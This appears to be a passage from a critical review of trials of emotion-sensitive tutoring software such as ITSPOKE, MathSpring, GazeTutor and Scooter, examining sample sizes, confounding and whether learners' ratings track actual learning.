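One result seems to support the view that students simply needed more time. Classes that used MathSpring heavily did better on the state test than classes that didn't use it, after adjustment for earlier scores. Classes with medium or low use did about as well as those without it.

This does not show that heavy use raised scores, because the trial randomly assigned which teachers got MathSpring but not how much they used it. A teacher who gets 25 children logged in every week may also be better organised, lose less time to bad behaviour and set more homework. Her class might have done well with any software or none. Adjusting for earlier scores does not remove that advantage, just as it does not for a volunteer teacher's class.

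This pattern could arise even if the tutor had no effect. Suppose that 10 of the 30 classes with MathSpring have very well-organised teachers and would average 64 on the test with or without it, while the other 20 would average 61. All 30 together would average 62, and so would the 30 classes without MathSpring if they had the same mix of teachers. If the well-organised teachers use the tutor most, the high-use classes will beat the comparison group by 2 points, and the remaining classes will be 1 point behind it, close enough to count as "comparable".

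The mistake is comparing the best-organised third of one group with the whole of the other. A fair comparison would need the teachers in the other group who would have used MathSpring heavily if given it, and nobody knows for certain who they are. WestEd could have estimated who they were from teachers' experience and earlier use of technology, but the groups might still have differed in ways it had not measured. It would be more reliable to randomly assign classes to different amounts of use, such as 20 minutes or an hour a week, and check that teachers kept to them.

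### What a comparison with usual lessons can test

The WestEd trial compared the whole MathSpring product with whatever teachers were already doing. Teachers in the MathSpring group got personalised problems, hints, progress pages, companions, a dashboard and training. If their students had scored higher, the trial could not have shown whether the cause was the companions' sympathy, the dashboard or something else in the package.

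The lack of a difference is ambiguous for the same reason. The companions could have helped a little, but time on the computer could have displaced something more useful. Control teachers could also have been using other maths software that taught just as well, so MathSpring might be effective but no better than the alternatives. These possibilities matter more to researchers than to a school deciding whether to buy the product, since the school would get all its parts together.

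The trial can't show whether MathSpring made students feel better while they used it, either. WestEd planned to collect emotion-detector output only from the MathSpring classes, because the other classes didn't have the software. The attitude questionnaire covered both groups, but it was about maths in general. A girl might be less frustrated during a session with a friendly companion and still dislike maths at the end of the school year. The companions' effect on feelings in the smaller trial may therefore be real but last only while students use the tutor.

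To test the emotional part of MathSpring, researchers would have to give every class the tutor and vary only the companions, with one group hearing the companions' messages at random moments. The developers compared the tutor with and without companions in a small trial of 100 students, but those companions responded to effort. WestEd had enough classes for such a test but designed its trial to answer a different question.

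## Trials of tutors that change the teaching

MathSpring's companions offered pupils encouragement but did not change the maths. When a student sounds unsure, the spoken physics tutor ITSPOKE teaches more physics instead of offering sympathy.

### ITSPOKE's rule for hesitant answers

The plain version of ITSPOKE responds only to whether an answer is right, moving on after a correct answer and explaining the point after a wrong one. The responsive version also explains the point when an answer is correct but hesitant. In an example from *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012), the tutor asks what forces act on a man after he lets go of his keys, and the student says "gravity" as if asking a question. ITSPOKE confirms the answer, explains that gravity is the only force on the man and is the same as his weight, and asks which way it acts. On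 harder points, it takes the student through the reasoning with a series of questions.

The rule treats an uncertain correct answer, like a wrong one, as a sign that the student is stuck. The student may have guessed, and the tutor can't detect this if it moves on. In *Does Treating Student Uncertainty as a Learning Impasse Improve Learning in Spoken Dialogue Tutoring?*, Forbes-Riley and Litman estimated from earlier recordings that about a fifth of the points where students got stuck were correct but uncertain answers. Students who gave more of these answers tended to learn less, though the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.37, p = .07).

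Forbes-Riley and Litman first tested the rule on 60 students, while a hidden person judged who was uncertain. One group got extra explanation after hesitant correct answers, another only after wrong answers, and a third after wrong answers and a random 15% of correct ones. All three groups learned, but how much they learned did not depend on which version they got. Each student had worked through only one problem, which usually takes 20 to 25 minutes, and Forbes-Riley and Litman suspected that this was too short to produce a difference.

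### A hidden person spots the hesitation

The next trial, in 2007, was larger and longer, with 81 students and five problems. A hidden person again did the listening, and students used one of four versions:

- **Simple:** gave the same explanation after hesitant correct answers as after wrong ones.
- **Complex:** varied how it presented the explanation according to both how correct and how certain the student was.
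- **Plain:** explained only after wrong answers.
- **Random:** explained after wrong answers and after some correct ones chosen by chance.

Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, report that only students who used the simple version of the tutor learned more than the others. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, believe they were the first to show that responding to uncertainty can significantly improve learning. Tailoring the reply more finely to the student's state did not help.

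Students who used the simple version did better than those who used the plain one (p = .001). With about 20 students per version, that implies a difference of roughly 1.1 standard deviations. Specialists long believed that an entire intelligent tutoring system produced a gain of about 1 standard deviation, so it would be surprising if a few extra explanations helped as much. Significant results from small trials tend to be overestimates, and the true benefit is probably much smaller.

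It is also less clear that the simple version beat the random one, the comparison that shows whether the hesitation mattered. Drummond and Litman's summary suggests that it did. However, in *Adapting to Student Uncertainty Improves Tutoring Dialogues*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2009) analysed how efficiently the same students learned, and they list only the plain and complex versions as ones the simple version outperformed. That result at least suggests that the extra explanations were worth the time they took.

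### Software takes over

In 2008 the researchers replaced the hidden person with software and dropped the complex version. They randomly assigned 72 students to the simple, plain or random version. According to the review by D'Mello and colleagues, students with the simple version learned slightly more than the other two groups, but the difference was not significant. In *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) found a significant advantage only in a subset of students.

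They blame the detector, which missed so much uncertainty that students got fewer extra explanations than planned. This is probably right, because the researchers had trained the detector on recordings from 2007, when a person did the listening. When Drummond and Litman later trained a similar detector on those recordings and tested it on 53 of the 2008 students, its average recall was 54.6%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Also training it on recordings from the first 19 students to use the automated tutor raised its average recall to 68.3%.

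Forbes-Riley and Litman report two further findings in support of the rule. Students who got more of the extra explanations learned more, and students did better at the points in the conversation where the software correctly recognised their uncertainty and responded. Neither finding shows that timing matters, because students who get more extra explanations also get more physics teaching, and students whose hesitation is easy to hear may differ from those who hide it.

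The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With 24 students per version, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but only about an 18% chance of detecting one of 0.3. The 2008 result therefore does not refute the 2007 one. Still, the uncertainty rule clearly succeeded only when a trained person was listening, which no school can provide for every pupil.

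### Adding a response to disengagement

The researchers then tested whether ITSPOKE would teach better if it also responded to disengagement. When a disengaged student gave a wrong answer, the new version gave a short tip and then an easier, fill-in-the-blank form of the question. For example, if a student was asked to compare the velocities of a man and the keys in his hand and answered "vertical", ITSPOKE would point out that the keys are not moving relative to the man and ask what their velocities must therefore be.

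Forbes-Riley and Litman compared this version with the one that responded only to uncertainty, again using a hidden person. The 19 students whose tutor responded to both states had an average normalised gain of 0.58, compared with 0.65 for the 19 whose tutor responded only to uncertainty. The difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.05, so a large extra benefit is unlikely. The researchers had excluded two students, one from each group, whose scores fell, because they wanted to study cases of successful learning. The analysis should have included these students, because a tutor's failures also matter.

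Students who were often disengaged became slightly more motivated with the new responses, while those who were rarely disengaged became slightly less so. These subgroups had only 7 to 12 students each. Even with the new responses, students who gave a larger share of disengaged answers tended to learn less. The correlation between that share and learning was −0.65 in this group, compared with −0.77 in the other group.

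### Working through the 2014 trial

*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) tested three fully automatic versions of a spoken dialogue tutor with 67 students. One version responded to disengagement and uncertainty, one to disengagement only, and one to neither. The researchers expected students to learn most from the first version and least from the third.

The averages came out in that order. The normalised gains were 53.2%, 51.4% and 46.6%, but the differences were well within what chance could produce (p = .62). The largest gap, between responding to both states and responding to neither, is 6.6 percentage points. The standard errors of those two averages, which measure how much each would vary from sample to sample, are 5.0 and 4.7. The standard error of the gap is therefore

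√(5.0² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.9

and the 95% confidence interval is roughly

6.6 ± 1.96 × 6.9, or about −7 to 20 percentage points.

The test had 26 questions, and the average student got about half of them right beforehand, leaving about 13 to gain. The interval for the effect of responding to students' states runs from a loss of almost one correct answer to a worthwhile gain of about two and a half, or from about −0.3 to 0.9 standard deviations. A trial would need about 175 students per version to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to the one observed. This trial had 22 or 23 per version.

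The averages for men and women show that even the 6.6-point gap is a generous estimate.

| Version | Men's gain (number) | Women's gain (number) | Published average | Average over all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to neither | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Disengagement only | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| Disengagement and uncertainty | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) | 53.2% | 50.9% |

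The published averages match those obtained by weighting men and women equally, although 39 of the 67 students were women. This standard method gives extra weight to the seven men who did well with the most responsive version. If every student counts equally, the gap falls to 4.3 points and the interval shifts to about −9 to 17.

This trial also had no random-help version, so even a clear win could have come from the extra questions and explanations.

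### Men in one trial, women in another

The gender difference in 2014 was statistically significant (p = .02). Men whose tutor responded only to disengagement gained 23.5 points more than men with the plain version (p = .019). Women whose tutor responded only to disengagement gained 14 points less than women with the plain version, but the differences between versions were not significant for women.

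If both differences are real, the same progress charts, tips and easier questions helped men learn much more and made women learn less. It is hard to see why easier questions would have opposite effects, and chance is a simpler explanation. The average for 11 students has a standard error of 6.7 points, so chance could easily have made the average with the plain tutor 7 points too low for men and 7 points too high for women. Without those errors, the men's benefit would be about 16 points and the women's loss 7, and neither would be significant.

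In the 2007 trial, by contrast, women learned most from one of the two versions that responded to uncertainty, while men did not learn more from either, as Forbes-Riley and Litman report in *A user modeling-based performance analysis* (2009). The 81 students were divided among four versions, so there were only about ten students of each gender per version on average.

One version of the tutor in the 2014 trial included the response to uncertainty that had seemed to help women, so the trial partly tested that finding. Women who used this version gained 47.5%, less than the 54.6% for women who used the plain tutor. Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that the response to disengagement undermined the response to uncertainty in women. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it needs a separate trial.

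Another tutoring study, *The Mars and Venus Effect* (2015), also reports that women and men benefit differently from emotional support and from help with the task. Its outcomes included frustration and engagement, so men and women may well experience tutoring differently. But noise is currently the better explanation for the gender difference in learning from ITSPOKE, and these results don't justify building separate tutors for men and women.

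### Repeating what a distracted student missed

GazeTutor, the biology tutor that repeats what a student misses when her gaze wanders, relies on a simpler signal than hesitation in a voice. *Gaze tutor* (D'Mello, Olney and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in which 48 students each studied four topics, with these responses on some topics and without them on others.

The reminders to pay attention brought students' eyes back to the important parts of the screen, although they worked less well as the session went on.

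The responses raised deep-reasoning scores but hardly changed reported motivation or engagement, and their benefit depended on scholastic aptitude. Overall, students with high aptitude learned substantially more with the responsive version, those with average aptitude learned a little more, and those with low aptitude learned somewhat less. This is roughly the reverse of Affective AutoTutor's results, where sympathy seemed to help beginners and hold back students who knew more. One possible reason is that GazeTutor repeats the same content. A strong student who missed it only because she was distracted can follow it the second time. A weak student may have looked away because she didn't understand, in which case she needs a different explanation, but GazeTutor tells her off and repeats the same one.

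Repetition may also help students who were listening all along. The other version did not repeat content at random moments, so the trial can't show whether repeating it when a student looks away helps more than repeating it at any other time. Mills and colleagues' experiment with readers included that control, and the benefit in that experiment was smaller and less certain.

### Less boredom in fractions lessons

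The iTalk2Learn team tested its fractions tutor in classrooms. The tutor inferred pupils' feelings from their speech and their actions on the screen. Two statistical models, trained on data from the team's Wizard-of-Oz studies, then used these inferences to choose what kind of message to give and whether to interrupt the pupil with it. In the comparison version, messages depended only on pupils' performance.

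*Affecting off-task behaviour* (Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues, 2016) reports a stricter comparison than most, because pupils in both groups got feedback. Pupils whose tutor also took account of their feelings spent significantly less time off task. They were less bored too, but not significantly. Both groups learned a significant amount, and the group with the emotionally responsive tutor learned more, though the difference was not significant.

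A longer report, *Affective learning*, by Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues (2017), calls the evaluation a quasi-experiment and concludes that responding to feelings "may have an effect on learning". The two reports seem to describe the same evaluation, so they should not count as two successes. Because pupils were not randomly assigned to groups, the less bored pupils may also have had a livelier class or a stricter teacher.

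The results fit how the team built the tutor. In the Wizard-of-Oz pilot, they tracked pupils' feelings but not their learning. A system trained on such data should be good at reducing boredom, but it will teach better only if the messages that reduce boredom also help pupils learn.

Less time off task could still improve learning eventually. If pupils are off task for 10% of a 40-minute lesson instead of 20%, they gain four minutes of work. The effect on test scores would be hard to detect after a session or two, but the extra time would add up to more than two hours over 36 weekly lessons. A trial lasting a term or more could test whether the improvement lasts once the tutor is no longer new.

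### Scooter and students who game the system

Scooter the Tutor is a software character that researchers added to a tutor for scatterplots. When a student games the system by guessing or repeatedly asking for hints, Scooter gives her extra material. Forbes-Riley and Litman cite an evaluation in which this response reduced gaming and improved learning among the students who gamed most often.

*The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, 2012) later compared students' emotions with and without Scooter. Boredom, confusion and engaged concentration were about equally common in both groups, and students moved between them in much the same way. Bored students tended to stay bored whether or not Scooter was there. The groups differed significantly only in how often students were in a neutral state.

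Students liked Scooter and learned more with it, but the learning doesn't seem to have come from a change in how they felt. The extra material probably helped because it covered work that students had skipped. Ana's tutor could similarly give her another bracket to expand when she copies a solution from the screen, without having to detect whether she copied it out of boredom, frustration or a wish to go home.

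However, separate studies measured learning and emotion, so feelings may have changed in the students whose learning improved. Scooter's benefit is also a subgroup effect, though a more plausible one than most, because a response to gaming can do little for students who never game.

### Robot tutors

*Affect-Aware Student Models for Robot Tutors*, by Spaulding, Gordon and Breazeal, describes an experiment by Szafir and Mutlu in which a robot told a story to students wearing a brain-wave sensor. When the readings suggested that attention was falling, the robot made exaggerated gestures, and students recalled the story better. Like GazeTutor, this robot responded to attention more than emotion. Recalling a story is also a narrower achievement than solving a new problem.

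A robot chess tutor from the LIREC project estimated children's feelings from game events and sensors, and offered support by mirroring those feelings. Spaulding and colleagues cite it as evidence that such robots can make lessons more engaging and empathic, which is a different outcome from improving children's chess.

One study used recordings of children aged 4 to 8 playing a storytelling game on a tablet. For 25 children, a robot sat opposite and sometimes asked for help finding a word on the screen. For another 13, a cardboard box hid the robot, and its voice came from the same speakers. Software rated the children's facial expressions as stronger, on average, in the group that could see the robot.

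The researchers then used the expressions to estimate what each child could read. The usual method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, updates the probability that a child has mastered a skill after each right or wrong answer. Suppose that there is an even chance that a girl can match a word to its first letter. Children with the skill answer correctly 90% of the time and others 30%, so a correct answer raises the probability to 75%. The new method also takes account of whether she smiled or looked engaged. If children with the skill smile on 60% of questions and others on 40%, a smile raises the probability further:

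odds = (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 4.5, which is a probability of 82%.

The software uses recordings to estimate how likely students are to smile when they have each skill and when they lack it, so a smile can count for or against mastery. This is useful because Whitehill and colleagues found that students who smiled more learned less.

Adding children's expressions improved the estimates of what they knew. But Spaulding and colleagues made these estimates from recordings after the sessions, so the robot did not use them to choose what to teach. The study also did not measure learning gains. It does suggest that emotional signals could have a use besides comforting children, since a tutor with a better idea of what a child knows can choose a better next question.

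### Does changing the teaching work better than sympathy?

Changing the teaching has a better record of raising test scores than offering sympathy and encouragement. The simple version of ITSPOKE, GazeTutor and Scooter each raised learning in at least one trial, though students' feelings barely changed with GazeTutor and Scooter. Sympathy and encouragement have produced gains mostly in subgroups, such as Affective AutoTutor's beginners. The main exception is the trial in which messages about ability helped frustrated cadets, but the follow-up did not reproduce that result.

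The comparison favors changes to the teaching, though, because students in these trials usually got more teaching. GazeTutor repeated content, Scooter gave extra material, and ITSPOKE added explanations. Extra explanation tends to help students whatever they feel, as Pon-Barry and colleagues found when their tutor paraphrased or gave reminders after every answer. A brief, kind message contains no subject matter, so it can improve learning only by affecting how the student feels.

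Only the three trials of ITSPOKE's uncertainty rule included students who got the same explanations at random. The rule had no significant advantage over random help in the trials with 60 and 72 students, and its advantage in the trial with 81 is uncertain. A designer choosing between a sympathetic message and another explanation should therefore choose the explanation, but might do just as well by giving it after every difficult question, without a detector.

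The more successful responses also relied on signals that were more specific to the lesson than a general feeling such as frustration. When a student says "gravity" hesitantly, the tutor can infer that she is unsure about the forces on a falling man, and when her eyes wander, it can identify the sentence she missed. The tutor can tell from Ana's sigh that she is unhappy, but it has to look at her algebra to find out that she is having trouble with the bracket.

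## Checking whether learners' ratings track what they learned

A pupil can rate her tutor in a few seconds, while a good test of what she learned takes half an hour and ideally a second sitting a week later. Designers who want to compare many versions of a tutor may therefore collect ratings instead of test scores. A rating used this way is a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. It is safe to use only if changes to the tutor that raise or lower ratings also move learning in the same direction.

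### When a rating can replace a test

Most of the theory of surrogate outcomes comes from medicine, where the real outcome can take years to appear. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a well-known example. People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat were more likely to die of heart disease, and a new drug made these heartbeats less common. Regulators approved the drug on that evidence, but later trials found that it increased deaths from heart disease. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

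*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions. The first is whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome, which researchers can check in a single group of patients. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more, which requires several randomised trials that measured both.

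The answers can differ sharply. Among women treated for breast cancer before surgery, those whose tumour had disappeared by the time of the operation had less than half the risk of relapse or death. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. By contrast, in trials of drugs for one type of breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without the disease returning explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

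The same thing can happen with a tutor. In this invented example, 100 pupils use a plain tutor and 100 similar pupils use a comforting one, and each pupil gives either three or five stars.

| | Plain tutor | Comforting tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who give five stars | 40, with an average gain of 20 points | 80, with an average gain of 14 points |
| Pupils who give three stars | 60, with an average gain of 10 points | 20, with an average gain of 4 points |
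| Average rating | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Average learning gain | 14 points | 12 points |

With either tutor, pupils who give five stars learn 10 points more than those who give three, because pupils who find algebra easy tend both to enjoy the lesson and to do well on the test. A designer who had seen only the plain tutor's results would expect a tutor with 80 five-star ratings to produce an average gain of 18 points. The comforting tutor gets 80 five-star ratings, but its average gain is 12. It is so pleasant that 40 pupils who would have given the plain tutor three stars give it five, but it shows solutions so readily that every pupil learns 2 points less than they would have with the plain tutor.

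*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, taken from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Applied to tutors, they are:

- With either tutor, pupils who give higher ratings tend to learn more.
- The new tutor raises ratings at every level of the scale.
- Among pupils who give the same rating, those with the new tutor learn at least as much as those with the old one.

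If S is the rating, Y is the learning gain, and 1 and 0 mark the new and old tutors, the third condition is

P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s), for every rating s and every gain y.

The comforting tutor meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because pupils who give it five stars gain 14 points, compared with 20 for pupils who give the plain tutor five stars. Checking the third condition requires test scores, which the designer hoped to avoid using.

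Designers can at least ask how likely a rating is to mislead them. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, and the surrogate deserves more trust if the answer to all of them is "probably not":

- **Could the treatment harm the outcome by another route?** A tutor that comforts pupils may also give them less practice.
- **Could something else explain the link between surrogate and outcome?** Pupils who already know some algebra may both like the tutor more and learn more from it.
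- **Could the treatment improve the surrogate in the wrong people?** Kind words may please pupils who would have worked hard anyway and do nothing for those whose effort depends on their mood.

For an emotionally responsive tutor, the answer to all three questions is closer to "quite possibly". Ratings can also stop tracking learning when teachers act on them. If a school gives extra lessons to classes that dislike their tutor, those classes may end up with higher scores than classes that like theirs.

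### What students thought of AutoTutor and ITSPOKE

In the trial of Affective AutoTutor, whose sympathetic responses seemed to help only beginners, learners also rated the tutors. Their ratings of engagement, enjoyment and how much they had learned did not correlate with their learning gains. However, D'Mello and colleagues report that learners' ratings of how closely the tutor resembled a human tutor strongly predicted learning. These ratings rose from the first session to the second, and rose more with the affective version.

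That suggests a rating of how human the tutor seems could stand in for a test of learning, but the rating was also related to the quality of the tutor's feedback. AutoTutor has to interpret what students type, so students who write clearly probably get more fitting replies. They may then find the tutor more human and also learn more, without either causing the other. A warmer voice might raise the rating without changing the feedback. Researchers would need to compare many versions of the tutor to find out whether the rating can replace a test, and this trial compared only two.

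ITSPOKE's designers, Forbes-Riley and Litman, checked whether students preferred the version that taught them best. In the 2007 trial, a hidden person judged students' uncertainty, and two versions of the system responded to it in different ways. The researchers compared learning and satisfaction for different kinds of student.

| Students | Learned more from | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Less expert | One responsive version | The other responsive version |
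| More expert | One responsive version | Neither |
| Women | One responsive version | The same version |
| Men | Neither | One responsive version |

Students preferred the more effective version in only one of the table's four rows. Each student used a single version, so "preferred" means that its users rated it higher than other students rated theirs. The rows also overlap, because every student belongs to one of the first two and one of the last two. With only about ten students of each gender per version, the table is poor evidence that women judge tutors better than men do. The result for less expert students is more worrying, because tutors are usually meant for beginners.

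Ratings from all the students in that trial were misleading too. Students learned most from the simple version, but they rated the quality of its replies lower than users of the complex version and the version that gave extra help at random rated theirs. A more specific question was somewhat more informative, but only for the simple version, whose users tended to learn more if they felt the tutor had made them less uncertain.

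### The algebra agent that pupils were said to prefer

Two accounts of what seems to be the same experiment on the add-on to the algebra tutor Aplusix differ. D'Mello and colleagues' review describes 80 learners who preferred the version with the add-on, and this looked like a clear case of higher satisfaction without more learning. *Development of an Affect-Sensitive Agent for Aplusix* (Andallaza and Rodrigo, 2013), the developers' account, describes 90 pupils aged 12 to 14 at a public high school in Metro Manila. A third used Aplusix alone, a third used it with an animated character called Grimace, and a third used it with a newer version of Grimace that interrupted engaged pupils less often.

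The pupils took a ten-question factoring test before and after 45 minutes with the tutor. Learning gains averaged 0.55 without Grimace, 0.58 with the older version and 0.52 with the newer one (p = .78). With 30 pupils per group, the experiment could have missed an effect of almost half a standard deviation in either direction.

Only pupils who had used Grimace filled in the survey about it, so the experiment could not show whether they preferred having it to not having it. The developers report that pupils preferred the newer Grimace to the older one, but even this is doubtful because the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the survey's eight statements. The difference was significant (p = .002) only when Andallaza and Rodrigo averaged each group's ratings for each statement and compared the eight pairs of averages. That test shows that the difference was consistent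 across statements, but not that it would appear again with other pupils. If one group of 30 happened to be slightly more generous in its ratings, all eight of its averages would be higher.

The average difference was about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. Pupils in both groups agreed strongly that Grimace cared about their learning, but they also seem to have leaned towards agreeing that it ignored their feelings. Some may have agreed with the survey's statements regardless of their content. The experiment found no clear effect on learning and did not test whether responding to emotions made pupils like Aplusix more.

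Poor detection may also explain the lack of a learning effect. Grimace classified pupils as bored when they took many steps and a long time, and it labelled more than half of its log entries as boredom. Baker and colleagues had observed boredom only about 5% of the time.

### Agents that show emotion

Many more studies have measured feelings and learning with animated characters that show emotion while they teach. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Can Affective Agents Improve the Effectiveness of Multimedia Learning?*, reviewed these studies and calculated the median effect for each outcome. An earlier meta-analysis by Guo and Goh (2015) reported its results as correlations. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to an effect size as follows:

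d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

| Outcome | Wang and colleagues (d) | Guo and Goh (r) | Guo and Goh, converted to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.45 | not compared here | not compared here |
| Motivation | 0.52 | .35 | 0.75 |
| Learning | 0.14 to 0.32 | .26 to .29 | 0.54 to 0.61 |

On a common scale, both reviews show a larger effect on motivation than on learning. The effect on learning is at least 70% of the effect on motivation in Guo and Goh's review, but between about 25% and 60% in Wang and colleagues' review.

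Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the reviews combined their studies. A meta-analysis normally calculates a weighted average, which a few very large effects can pull up, while a median doesn't depend on how large those effects are. If five trials found effects of 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.6 and 1.8, their median would be 0.15 and their plain average 0.53, so the same trials could support either review. But a median counts a trial with 20 learners as much as one with 200.

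Wang and colleagues also included newer studies, some of which found no benefit to learning. In one of these, a 2016 experiment by Guo and Goh themselves, a character in a library-skills game smiled and encouraged players after wrong answers. Of the 32 studies that measured learning, 14 found a benefit, 17 found no significant difference and one found harm. Motivation rose in 16 of the 17 studies that measured it. Counting studies exaggerates the contrast, because a small trial is much more likely to detect an effect of 0.5 than one of 0.2. Still, a designer who relied on motivation ratings would have approved almost every character, including many with no detectable effect on learning.

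The gap was widest in an experiment by Horovitz and Mayer, in which university students learned about probability from a happy or a bored instructor. The happy instructor raised positive emotion and motivation by about 1.8 standard deviations each, but students did not learn significantly more. The effect on feelings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the experiment compared the happy instructor with a bored one instead of a neutral one.

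These figures do not measure what happens when a tutor responds to emotion. Wang and colleagues distinguish "expressive" agents, which show the same smile or enthusiasm to everyone and so need no emotion detector, from "empathic" ones, which react to the learner. But some agents in the empathic group react only to right and wrong answers. In two experiments by Xie listed in the review, an agent commented on learners' emotions. Positive emotion rose by 0.07 and 0.19 standard deviations, but neither increase was significant. Most of the studies used university students and lessons of less than ten minutes, so they provide little evidence about a child who works with the same character all term.

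### When better teaching feels worse

The reviews show that a change can improve learners' feelings a lot and their learning only a little. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found that replacing a lecture with an active class moved the two in opposite directions. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two classes late in the term. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, and the other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids.

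Students got the same handouts, sample problems and solutions in the lecture and the active class. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around to help, and then saw the same solution. At the end, students in both classes rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the test had not seen the teaching materials.

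Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also preferred the lectures and rated the teaching in them more highly. Differences in how generously students rate cannot explain this, because every student rated both kinds of class.

Deslauriers and colleagues think students judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed and 14 described frustration and confusion. Students seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly, when it was helping them. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people who watched a polished speaker expected to remember more than people who watched a hesitant one, but remembered the same amount.

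This is a serious problem for a tutor designed to relieve frustration. If software had detected how students felt in the active class and responded by explaining each solution before they tried the problem, it would have turned the class into the lecture, and students would have given it higher ratings and learned less.

How much students felt they had learned was more strongly linked to how much they had learned on tests among those who had scored higher on an earlier test of basic physics concepts (p < .05). If that holds more widely, ratings are least reliable for beginners, as they seemed to be with ITSPOKE.

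The experiment has limits. The instructors set out to make the lectures as smooth as possible, which may have widened the gap in ratings, and the tests came straight after class. Other studies suggest that the reversal depends on the students and the question:

- **Medical students.** In a randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more in active sessions than in lectures. They had all finished a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their learning. However, their earlier academic performance made no difference to the result.
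- **Undergraduates in ordinary courses.** In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Nobody assigned these students to classes at random, so the courses may have differed in other ways.
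- **Psychology students.** Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomised tutorial groups to analyse data from an experiment they had taken part in or ready-made data. The 39 students who completed the questionnaire had more knowledge and confidence after the active version, but their satisfaction was no higher.

In the psychology trial, confidence rose along with knowledge, but satisfaction did not. So a pupil's answer to "Could you expand 4(y − 5) on your own?" is probably a better guide to her learning than her answer to "Did you enjoy the lesson?"

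Opinions can also change while the teaching stays the same. In another course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk early in the term on the evidence that active learning works and on how a smooth lecture can mislead students about how much they have learned. At the end of term, 75% of students said the talk had made them more favourable towards active learning. There was no comparison group, but if the talk did change their opinions, a tutor could also raise its ratings by explaining its methods better.

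### Whether students learn more from teachers they rate highly

Universities have used ratings in place of measures of learning for decades. Nearly all colleges in North America ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the answers in decisions about pay and promotion. Researchers test whether these ratings track learning by studying courses taught in parallel sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same final exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores. This test is close to the second of Buyse and colleagues' questions because it compares what different teachers achieve, not how different students in one class feel.

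The main evidence that ratings track learning has long been a meta-analysis by Peter Cohen (1981), *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*. Across 68 courses, exam scores had an average correlation of .43 with ratings of the teacher and .47 with ratings of the course. Cohen concluded that students were fairly good at telling which teachers had taught them the most.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, repeated the exercise with 97 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Their estimates shrink as they correct for more problems:

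| Studies | Average correlation | After correcting for the bias of small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | .23 | .12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability | .16 | −.06 |

The correction matters because most of the studies compared ten or fewer sections. A correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant with five sections, but only .20 with 100. If journals prefer significant results, published correlations will therefore be inflated most in small studies. The adjustment for earlier knowledge matters because students usually choose their sections, and able students may both score well and give high ratings.

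The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −.17 to .07, so any positive link is probably too small to be useful. The three largest studies, with 190, 119 and 85 sections, found correlations of .04, −.26 and −.09, but the next two, with 82 and 75 sections, found .21 and .29. Some courses may therefore have a modest link between ratings and learning. Uttl and colleagues also point to two large studies in which students of highly rated teachers did worse in later courses, which could happen if those teachers made the subject feel easier than it is.

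Researchers' conflicts of interest may also have influenced the older results. In a second meta-analysis, *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019) concluded that the size of the published correlations depended on whether the researchers had such a conflict. These conflicts can arise when researchers have helped to design the rating form or work for a company that sells one.

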